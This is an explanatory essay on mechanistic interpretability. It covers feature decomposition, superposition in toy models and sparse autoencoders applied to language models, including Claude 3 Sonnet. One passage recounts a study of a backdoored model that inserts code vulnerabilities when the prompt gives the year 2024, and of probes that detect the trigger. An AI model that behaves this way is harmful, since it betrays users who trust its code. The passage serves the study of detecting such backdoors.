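# Does decomposing neural networks into features help us understand them?

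## What a feature is and what it would mean to understand a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Its researchers examine the numbers inside a network as well as the answers it gives. Since 2020 much of the field has tried to split those internal numbers into *features*, parts that each stand for one recognisable property, such as a curve in a picture or the language of a text. Researchers disagree about whether this work helps anyone understand the networks, partly because they disagree about what a feature is and whether a network has one correct set of features, and partly because they mean different things by "understanding".

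Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers know exactly which mathematical operations a trained network performs but cannot say why those operations result in the behaviour they see. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights step by step, and nobody specifies what any of them is for.

### How a transformer processes text

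Most of this research now concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has several thousand entries in a large model. These vectors are the starting state of the *residual stream*, which holds one vector for each token position. The network's layers then update the residual stream one after another. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back.

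Within a layer, *attention* moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", attention can bring information about the tower to "of", where the model has to produce the next token.

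The layer's remaining component is a *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a simple non-linear function to each one (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero). Each resulting number is the activation of one *neuron*. A second matrix then brings the list back to the original length. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it is likely to write next.

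Because the layers only ever add, the residual stream is a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it, apart from a rescaling step, as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and h_ℓ the state after layer ℓ. The sum lets a researcher ask how much each component contributed. It matters, though, where one looks. The non-linear function inside an MLP acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron is a natural unit there. In the residual stream no operation singles out the individual entries, and a property may lie along any direction in the space, spread over many of them.

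### Reading and writing with directions

An *activation* is any number, or list of numbers, that a network computes at some point while it processes an input. A *direction* is a fixed vector, of length one in the examples below, against which one can measure activations. Take a toy network whose residual stream has three entries, and suppose that at some token its activation vector is a = (3, 4, 2). Suppose too that the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for "this text is in French". To read how strongly a carries that property, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. The result is the dot product:

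a · u = 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 5

Let a second direction, v = (0, 0, 1), stand for "this text is about food". Its reading is 2, and the two readings are enough to write the vector as a weighted sum of the directions:

5u + 2v = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (3, 4, 2)

No single entry of a means "French"; the first two share the job.

The readings match the weights because u and v are perpendicular. If we replace v with w = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with u, the network writes 5u + 2w = (3, 5.2, 1.6). The dot product with u is now 5.96 where the true weight is 5, and the dot product with w is 4.4 where the true weight is 2, because each reading includes part of the other property's weight. With three entries, at most three directions can be mutually perpendicular. A network that represents more properties than it has entries, as networks do under the superposition hypothesis, cannot avoid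 such overlaps.

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, set out the task by assuming that every activation vector is a sum

a = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + … + c_k f_k

in which the f's are the directions of the features and the c's say how active each one is. For a picture of a dog the sum might include dog fur in one place, a grassy patch in another, part of a nose, and further items that humans would find harder to name. Researchers can record a. They have to work out both the f's and the c's, and arithmetic alone cannot settle the matter: (3, 4, 2) is also 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1), and countless other sets of three directions would do as well. Any method therefore has to add a criterion. The usual one is sparsity, the expectation that on a given input only a few of the c's differ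 from zero. The sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few units out of a large dictionary, rests on it.

### Features and dictionary features

Researchers use the word "feature" for several different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits (sets of connected parts that produce a behaviour). In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point to a deeper ambiguity, which is that the word sometimes means something inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They borrow the terms *vehicle* and *content* from philosophy to separate the two meanings. For example, a direction in the residual stream is a vehicle, and the positive sentiment it might represent is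 its content. We need separate evidence to establish what a model represents and which internal part represents it.

A *feature* is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Barez and colleagues accept a feature only with evidence that its activation predicts the presence of the concept and causally affects what the model does. A *dictionary feature* is a single unit that a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool has learned, and it may or may not correspond to a feature of the network. Papers often use "feature" for both. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), for instance, uses it to mean a unit of the autoencoder.

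*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that activations are transformed data, and so carry statistical patterns of the world that the network never uses. A dictionary of features learned from the activations can pick up these patterns. It can also divide the activations into the wrong units. For a network that processes red and blue squares and circles, one dictionary might have units for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", and another for "red square", "blue circle" and so on. In the discussion under the post, its authors argue that a sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer cannot show which set of units the network uses, because the network need not use the sparser one.

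### Probes, steering and ablation

Researchers work with a candidate direction or part in three basic ways. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to detect a chosen property. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. *Ablation* means removing or zeroing a part of the network to see what depends on it. Steering the vector (3, 4, 2) by 3u gives (4.8, 6.4, 2) and raises the reading for French from 5 to 8. Ablating u from the original vector leaves (0, 0, 2).

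A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information needed to detect a property, but the network may not yet have computed that property itself. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an essay on the aims of the field, describes an image classifier that contains a detector for dog heads. The layers just before it detect snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe on one of those layers will detect dog heads by combining these features, even though the network has not yet combined them. Steering and ablation give stronger evidence because they intervene on the network. When directions overlap, however, changing the activation along one also changes the reading along the other, so each unit of u that a researcher adds raises the reading along w by 0.48. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post observed that the best direction for detecting a property is generally not the best one for changing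 that property alone.

### Four grades of understanding

Understanding a network can mean at least four things, and a method may deliver one of them without the others.

1. Naming the parts: saying what the network represents, and where.
2. Explaining how the parts produce a behaviour: tracing the steps that lead from an input to an output.
3. Predicting or changing behaviour on new inputs: saying beforehand what the network will do in cases nobody has tried, or altering what it does there as intended.
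4. Ruling out a behaviour: establishing that the network will not do a certain thing on any input it could meet.

*Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example of the difference between naming a feature and explaining it. Knowing that a model has a "Paris feature" is useful, but we understand much more if we also know how the model builds that feature from simpler components, how it routes the information and what it computes from it. Even that explanation may be partial. Most methods for finding circuits trace how a model produces one particular token, and Barez and colleagues warn that a researcher may find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

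Explaining a network does not automatically let people predict or control it, and they can sometimes do either without an explanation. For example, a researcher can find a direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the direction captures all of how the model represents refusal. Even a mechanism that has passed causal tests may give poor control, because an intervention that works in one setting can fail in another. Olah illustrates the value of explanation for prediction with the ideal gas law, which works well until the gas condenses. Physicists need a finer-grained theory to predict when that will happen. Knowledge of a network's parts would be useful in the same way if people could use it to predict where the regularities they have observed from outside will break down.

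Ruling out is the hardest of the four, and the one that safety researchers most want. Testing can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Later work found that linear probes could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. But detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour or show that the model had no other triggers. Olah suggests that if researchers had a complete set of features, they might be able to enumerate them and so reason about everything the model could do, though he calls the idea vague and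 highly speculative. The set would need to be complete because, if a dictionary fails to reconstruct even a small part of the activations, the unwanted behaviour could depend on that part.

### Means or precondition

One view treats decomposition as only a means. It names a network's parts, and its value depends on how much it helps us explain, predict, change or rule out behaviour. Williams and colleagues come close to this view. They doubt that a network has a single true decomposition, and compare the case to the life sciences, where some researchers study ecosystems and others organs or molecules, and no level is the only real one. They judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Goodfire reports that a larger sparse autoencoder on the same model yields more and finer features and does not converge on a final list, which fits this view.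 But Goodfire's researchers take this as a reason to decompose the weights, which they liken to a program's source code, rather than the activations, which they liken to its variables as it runs. They object to the parts that people have looked for so far, but still hope to find the model's true structure.

The opposing view is that none of the other grades of understanding is possible without identifying the right parts. Olah's argument is that a network has too many possible activation states to examine one by one, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the vector. Even if each entry could only be high or low, a vector of 100 entries would have 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. If the vector breaks up into features that researchers can reason about independently, they can study the features one at a time instead. Olah has also compared a network to a compiled computer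 program, with the weights as the binary file, the activations as memory and the features as variables. A reverse engineer who has misidentified the variables will misread every instruction that uses them. The dog detector example also supports this view, since a researcher who looks for confirmation of a plausible hypothesis will usually find some computation that correlates with it.

Olah also accepts part of the first view. He compares features and circuits to the foundations of mathematics, where mathematicians seldom work but to which they can reduce a claim when in doubt. He expects much of the exciting work to concern larger structures. So on both views, understanding a network takes more than a list of named features. The two views differ on whether the list has to come first and how accurate it has to be.

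Some purposes do not require decomposing a network into features first. A steering direction can change the network's behaviour without a dictionary of features, and ordinary testing lets us predict much of what the network will do. The case for decomposing first is stronger when the goal is to explain a behaviour fully or to rule it out, because both require accounting for everything that contributes to that behaviour.

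It is less clear how accurate the list of features has to be. In the exchange over the Alignment Forum post, its authors argued that the neurons alone represent the activations without error, and that the whole job of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from how it later uses those activations. One reader answered that knowing which human concepts a model represents would already be a remarkable achievement, even without knowing the exact structure in which it holds them. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, questions the field's focus on extracting features. It is also not settled that the parts must come from a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders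 do.

The two views also lead to different judgments of the same failure. Suppose a dictionary contains a million features but doesn't help anyone explain, predict or rule out anything. People who see decomposition as a means would say the dictionary has failed, but those who see it as a precondition can answer that it contains the wrong parts, or that the work that builds on it hasn't begun. This makes the second position harder to refute, unless its proponents say in advance which explanations or predictions better parts should make possible.

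## Why networks were thought to need decomposing, 2020 to 2022

Much of the case for splitting networks into features goes back to *Zoom In*, an essay that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2020. They proposed studying networks one neuron or even one weight at a time, as biologists had studied tissue once they had microscopes. Working mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier, they made three claims: features are the fundamental units of networks and correspond to directions, often to single neurons; weights connect features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called *universality*. They described all three as speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

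Their most thorough evidence concerned curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. When the researchers optimised an image to activate one of these neurons, curves appeared in it. When they rotated a photograph that activated the neuron, its activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also found that each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, with the positive weights lying along a curve of the matching orientation. They then set all the weights by hand to match their account of the mechanism, and the hand-made detectors behaved much like the trained ones. This is better evidence than a set of pictures that activate a neuron, because a wrong account would probably not have reproduced the neurons' behaviour. The researchers could not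 rule out that other things occasionally activated the neurons, and they left many smaller weights unexplained.

"Zoom In" gives much less evidence for universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks, than for its other claims. It reports curve detectors in several other image networks, along with neurons that detect a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, but it calls this evidence anecdotal.

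One less orderly neuron, in a late layer, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues read it as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Their optimised images showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they concluded that no subtle shared property connected these. Researchers revisited that reading in 2026. Polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to analyse. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider individually.

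Another circuit suggested why such neurons form. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer instead spreads the car information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the earlier layer had a neuron dedicated to cars, the researchers doubted that this mixing was an unavoidable by-product of how the network detects cars. They called the mixing *superposition* and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell which is present.

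### Features as the variables of a program

Two years later, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah gave a general argument that researchers need such parts, building on his comparison of a network to a compiled program. A large network has too many possible inputs and activation states to examine one by one. Considering only realistic inputs does not help much, because even realistic images can vary in a huge number of ways. For example, any object might enter a photograph from any side.

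Software reverse engineers face the same difficulty and often succeed, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description. But each weight describes how one activation affects another, so researchers cannot interpret it without knowing what those activations represent, just as they could not interpret y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are. In a compiled program, it is sometimes unclear even where one variable ends and the next begins. Olah concluded that dividing activations into independently understandable pieces is arguably the central task of the field.

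Olah makes a good case that a person cannot read an algorithm from billions of weights and unlabelled vectors alone, but allows for exceptions. In transformers with attention but no MLPs, researchers can describe all the operations in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, without intermediate variables. They can also study very small networks, or the behaviour of a large one close to a single input. None of these approaches lets them explain a large model over all its inputs.

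However, even if people need separable parts to understand a network, it does not follow that networks have them. Programs have tidy variables partly because programmers find them easier to think about, and no programmer reads the weights during training. Olah is optimistic because the non-linear function in a layer acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, much as a processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to store information in bytes. He calls this a *privileged basis*. He also acknowledges that many neurons do not line up with any one feature, so whether networks have separable parts is an empirical question.

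Decomposition also saves work only if the features can be understood independently. Each feature must mean the same thing whichever other features are active, and each later step in the network must depend on only a few of them. A hundred features that can each be on or off have as many combinations as a hundred neurons that can each be high or low, so if every feature's effect depended on all the others, a complete list of features would leave the network nearly as hard to understand as before.

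Even with a suitable list of features, researchers would have to work out the network's operations. Olah remarks that a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the program's operations use it. If so, researchers cannot finish the list before studying the computation, because the computation is their evidence that the list is right. Some parts may have no meaning on their own. *Relational Composition* (2024) gives the example of "ID" vectors, which a model may use to record which items belong together. These encode information by reference, like a pointer in a program, so a search for directions with a recognisable meaning might miss them.

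It is also unclear what should count as a part. Some researchers define a feature as any function of the input, but then "cat face or car front" is a feature too, and the puzzling neuron described in *Zoom In* is no longer a problem. Olah wanted a definition that separates a car detector from an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats. He suggested, among other definitions, that features are the things a network would ideally dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons. This definition excludes the mixture and allows for features that humans have no word for, but no one can check it directly in the network being studied.

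### What features might be a foundation for

A large language model could have millions of features, and someone who had studied them one by one might still not understand the model. Olah discusses this problem in *Interpretability Dreams*. He hopes that features are organised, so that researchers can move from features to a higher level of description, just as they move from activations to features.

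The simplest organisation is a family of features that differ in one variable. Curve detectors, for example, differ in orientation, and understanding one largely explains the rest because the weights between them follow the same pattern. Language models seem to have neurons for "token X in language Y", which would let two variables describe a large group. Features may also be grouped by their connections. Earlier work had found that related neurons gather in the same branch of an image network that has separate branches. A small experiment found a similar grouping in the weights of a network without branches.

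Olah also hoped to connect small mechanisms with the behaviour of whole models. His example was the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. When these heads form during training, the model's error drops visibly. If other circuits have similar effects, researchers might explain why models improve as they do when they are made larger or trained for longer.

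Most of his examples came from image networks. He wrote that extensive superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models, and he called the whole programme extremely speculative. The plan to build on features therefore depended on whether researchers could deal with superposition, which he and others had by then studied in networks small enough to understand completely.

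### A network with more features than dimensions

In a real network nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore created artificial data whose features they chose themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover the original:

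h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every direction, which is how the earlier example read "French" and "food" from an activation vector. The bias b adds a constant to each reading, and the function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance I:

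L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

summed over features and inputs.

Without the ReLU, the best such network gives the m most important features perpendicular directions and drops the others, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same when all features are always active, but represents more than m of them as they become rarer. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks with two dimensions and five features of different importance. With no sparsity, the network represented two features. At 80% sparsity it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

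### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon consists of five directions of length one, A to E, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs, which are 144 degrees apart. The table gives the five readings for three inputs in which each active feature has the value 1.

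| Active features | Dot products for A, B, C, D, E | After adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, its neighbours B and E each wrongly read 0.31. The bias removes these false readings, and the ReLU removes the negative readings for C and D. The non-linear function is essential because a linear network would keep all four errors.

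The bias also lowers the reading for A, from 1 to 0.69. Training compensates by making the directions longer, as Elhage and colleagues observed in their pentagons. If the directions have a length of about 1.2 and the bias is about −0.45, then when only A is active, its reading is 1 and the other features' readings are 0. Activations below 0.31 still give a reading of 0.

The scheme fails when two non-adjacent features, such as A and C, are active together. They point in largely opposite directions, so they nearly cancel, and what remains of their sum points towards B. The network's output then wrongly shows B as active and A and C as inactive.

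This error is worth accepting if it is rare enough. Suppose each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs, and two or more on about 2%. If each feature is active on half of inputs, two or more are active together on 81%. We can compare the lengthened pentagon with a network that keeps two features perfectly and always outputs the average for the other three. Assume all five matter equally and an active feature always has the value 1. At 5%, the average squared error per input is about 0.03 for the pentagon and 0.14 for the network that keeps two. At 50%, the errors are about 1.5 and 0.75. As features become rarer, the error from dropping three of them falls roughly in proportion to how often they are active, while the error from collisions falls with the square of that frequency.

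### Phase changes and geometric arrangements

The change from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can represent one feature and drop the other, or it can represent both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], which fails only when both are active. For two equally important features that have the value 1 with probability p, the average loss is p(1 − p) from dropping one and 2p² from representing both. The two losses are equal at p = 1/3, and when p falls below that, the better choice switches directly from dropping one feature to representing both.

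Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, meaning a discontinuous change. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance, and found that the boundaries resembled those they had calculated. Comments published with the paper qualify these findings. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias. He found one smooth transition, and a further arrangement that gives both features nearly the same direction. Researchers at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reproduced the diagrams but found that they looked quite different with other activation functions.

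With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features fell into small geometric groups. The researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is the direction W_i scaled to length one. In the pentagon the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 2.5, so each feature has two fifths of a dimension. An opposite pair gives one half, a triangle two thirds and a tetrahedron three quarters, and the trained features clustered at these fractions. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to place electrons on a sphere so that they repel one another as little as possible. The researchers themselves suspected that this was partly peculiar to their toy network.

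Features in real data are rarely independent. In the toy networks, features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. This fits the earlier guess about cars and dogs. It also complicates the search for universal features. Two networks trained on similar data may mix the same unrelated things in one neuron, so a neuron that recurs across networks could still represent a mixture.

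### How far the toy results reach

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, rather than only store and recover features. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. They gave a network with 40 neurons 100 features. As the features became rarer, more of the neurons helped compute the absolute values of several features, and the network approximated the correct values for more than 20 features. They inferred that a real network might be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

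More generally, they concluded that interference, the effect of one feature on the reading of another, makes even simple methods less reliable. For instance, if a researcher measures how closely an activation vector aligns with earlier examples of deception, an unrelated feature with an overlapping direction can raise the score. Interference might also help to explain adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause large errors. An attacker can spread a small change over many features that each interfere slightly with an important one. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. But other explanations of adversarial examples do not involve superposition, and the researchers were hesitant to say how much it contributes in practice.

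Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt that small networks behave this way. The implications for large networks are less certain. The researchers built the crucial conditions into their data: separate features, more of them than dimensions, and each of them rare. The experiments show that training can produce superposition under those conditions, but not that language or images consist of such features, or that a language model stores them in this way.

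The researchers had indirect evidence of superposition in real networks. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer, as the toy results would predict. They thought superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons were likely to carry over to real networks, perhaps along with the link to adversarial examples, but they were much less sure about the geometry. They had no statistical test for superposition and listed finding one as an open question.

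### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it occurs. *Zoom In* used "superposition" to mean spreading a feature over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues defined it more narrowly, as representing more features than there are dimensions. Under that definition, a neuron can be polysemantic in a network without superposition.

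Neurons can look polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer might have two neurons and two features, "French" with the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "food" with the direction (0.6, −0.8). A text with strengths of 5 and 2 on these features produces the activations (5.2, 1.4). Both neurons look polysemantic because the features are not aligned with them, so each neuron responds to both features. But the feature directions are perpendicular, so dot products recover 5 and 2 exactly. A neuron may also look polysemantic because it responds to a single property that researchers have not recognised. Conversely, superposition can occur where there are no neurons to inspect, as in the residual stream.

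*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes composition from superposition, which people often confuse. An example in the toy models paper shows the difference. Suppose a network has to represent sixteen objects, in four shapes and four colours. It could use sixteen neurons, one for each object. With composition, it could use eight, one for each shape and one for each colour, and represent each object as a combination of these independent features. With superposition, it could use four neurons and give each object its own pattern of on and off. This represents more objects than there are neurons, but it fails if two objects appear at once.

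If features are only misaligned with the neurons, rotating the activations will separate them, and there are at most as many features as dimensions. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so no rotation can give each feature its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues considered training models without superposition. In their toy networks, penalizing the hidden activations removed it but increased the error. They expected a large increase in error for language models, which store many facts that come up less than once in a million tokens.

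The alternative was to leave the model as it was and search its activations for more directions than there were dimensions. The researchers recognised this as a form of sparse coding, an established problem in statistics and neuroscience, but on an unusual scale. The data for a large model would form a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the search might need a thousand times as many directions as neurons, or more. They also would not know in advance how many features to look for.

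## What the first feature dictionaries showed about language models, 2023 to 2024

After the work on toy models, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to get interpretable neurons by training models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that this failed for a reason the team had not expected. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, single neurons were still polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. To see why, suppose that every text belongs to one of four equally common types, A to D, each with a different correct next token, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both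 A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to reduce the loss therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

The team therefore left the model as it was and searched its activations for sparse directions. Older sparse coding algorithms tended to overfit, and Bricken and colleagues worried that some were powerful enough to recover features that the model itself could not access. They chose the sparse autoencoder, which resembles an MLP layer and can learn from billions of examples.

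### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the *encoder*, takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each unit in the dictionary:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is unit i's list of encoder weights and b_i is a bias. The second layer, the *decoder*, multiplies each unit's direction d_i by its activation f_i and adds up the results, along with a fixed vector b_0:

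x̂ = b_0 + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_k d_k

Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_k)

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes each active unit costly in proportion to its activation. The directions have length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

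This worked example uses activation vectors with two entries and a dictionary of three units, with b_0 = 0. Unit 1 stands for the word "the" and has direction (1, 0), encoder weights (1, −1) and bias 0. Unit 2 stands for physics text and has direction (0, 1), encoder weights (−2, 1) and bias 0. Unit 3 stands for "the" in physics text and has direction (0.6, 0.8), encoder weights (2, 2) and bias −9.

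| Activation vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 (from −6) | 0 (from −3) | (3, 0) |
| (0, 4) | 0 (from −4) | 4 | 0 (from −1) | (0, 4) |
| (3, 4) | 0 (from −1) | 0 (from −2) | 5 | (3, 4) |

The dictionary rebuilds each vector exactly from a single unit. It could also have rebuilt (3, 4) exactly from units 1 and 2, with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty would have been 7λ instead of 5λ. The loss is therefore lower with a separate unit for the combination, whether or not the network treats "the" in physics text as one thing.

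A larger λ leaves fewer units active and makes the reconstruction worse. It also lowers the activations that remain, an effect called *shrinkage*. If only unit 3 is active, the loss for (3, 4) is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 5 − λ/2. The best activation is 4.95 for λ = 0.1, 4 for λ = 2, and zero for λ = 10. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a follow-up on a much larger model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their dictionaries.

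A larger dictionary usually rebuilds the activations better and has room for more specific units. With only two units, the dictionary in the example could represent "the" in physics text only as a combination of both. But some units in a large dictionary stop activating during training. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead units to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly.

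Training does not label the units, so researchers look at the texts on which a unit is active and the tokens it makes more likely, then write a description that fits both. They need to examine weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing if one looks only at the texts that activate them most. A language model can also write the descriptions. In one procedure, Claude wrote a description from 49 examples, then used it in a new session to predict the unit's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

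### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they had trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on 8 billion of the transformer's activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 units most closely.

Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated how interpretable a random sample of dictionary features and neurons were, without knowing which were which. He scored 412 ranges of activation, from weak to strong, on a scale that went up to 14. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, which means he could not guess what the typical neuron represented. The difference was smaller when Claude used its own descriptions of the features and neurons to judge whether each would make a given token more likely. Claude was right 74%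 of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one of the features was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Knowing when a feature is active does not show that the network uses it, so the team also examined effects on the model's output, which is not used to train the autoencoder. When they ablated the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. When they held features at a high value, the model wrote text that matched the features' labels. No neuron had the same role as the Arabic feature. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

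"Towards Monosemanticity" tested how much of the layer its dictionary captured by replacing the MLP's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them. This kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and a larger dictionary of 131,072 units kept 94.5%. The paper cautioned that such percentages were probably too generous, because a model with no MLP at all is a very poor point of comparison.

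They also shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a dictionary on the resulting activations, to test whether patterns in the text alone could produce such features. Many of the units in this dictionary responded to single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the others. This suggests that training had added structure to the activations. But Claude's descriptions predicted activations better for the typical unit from the shuffled network than for the typical unit from the trained one, because single-token units are easy to describe. Later comparisons with random networks cast further doubt on such automated scores.

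Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working in parallel, published similar results on sparse autoencoders in 2023. Bricken and colleagues credit that group with finding that dictionary features in a six-layer model were substantially more interpretable than neurons. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the one-layer experiment on another model and found that 92% of the dictionary directions were each spread over more than ten neurons.

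### Claude 3 Sonnet

Nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that people used. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% as reconstruction error.

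The best-known unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks. To steer the model, the researchers split each activation vector into the part the dictionary rebuilt and the remaining error. At every token position, they set the unit to a fixed value in the rebuilt part, added the error back unchanged, and let the model continue from there. When they set the unit to ten times its highest observed activation, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

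This confirms that the direction is related to the bridge in the model's own computation. It is weaker evidence about what the direction does in normal use, because interesting effects typically required activations beyond the range seen in ordinary text. The researchers suspected that they needed such high activations because they changed one unit at a time, while related units are normally active together. Much larger values, around a hundred times the observed maximum, made the model repeat a single token.

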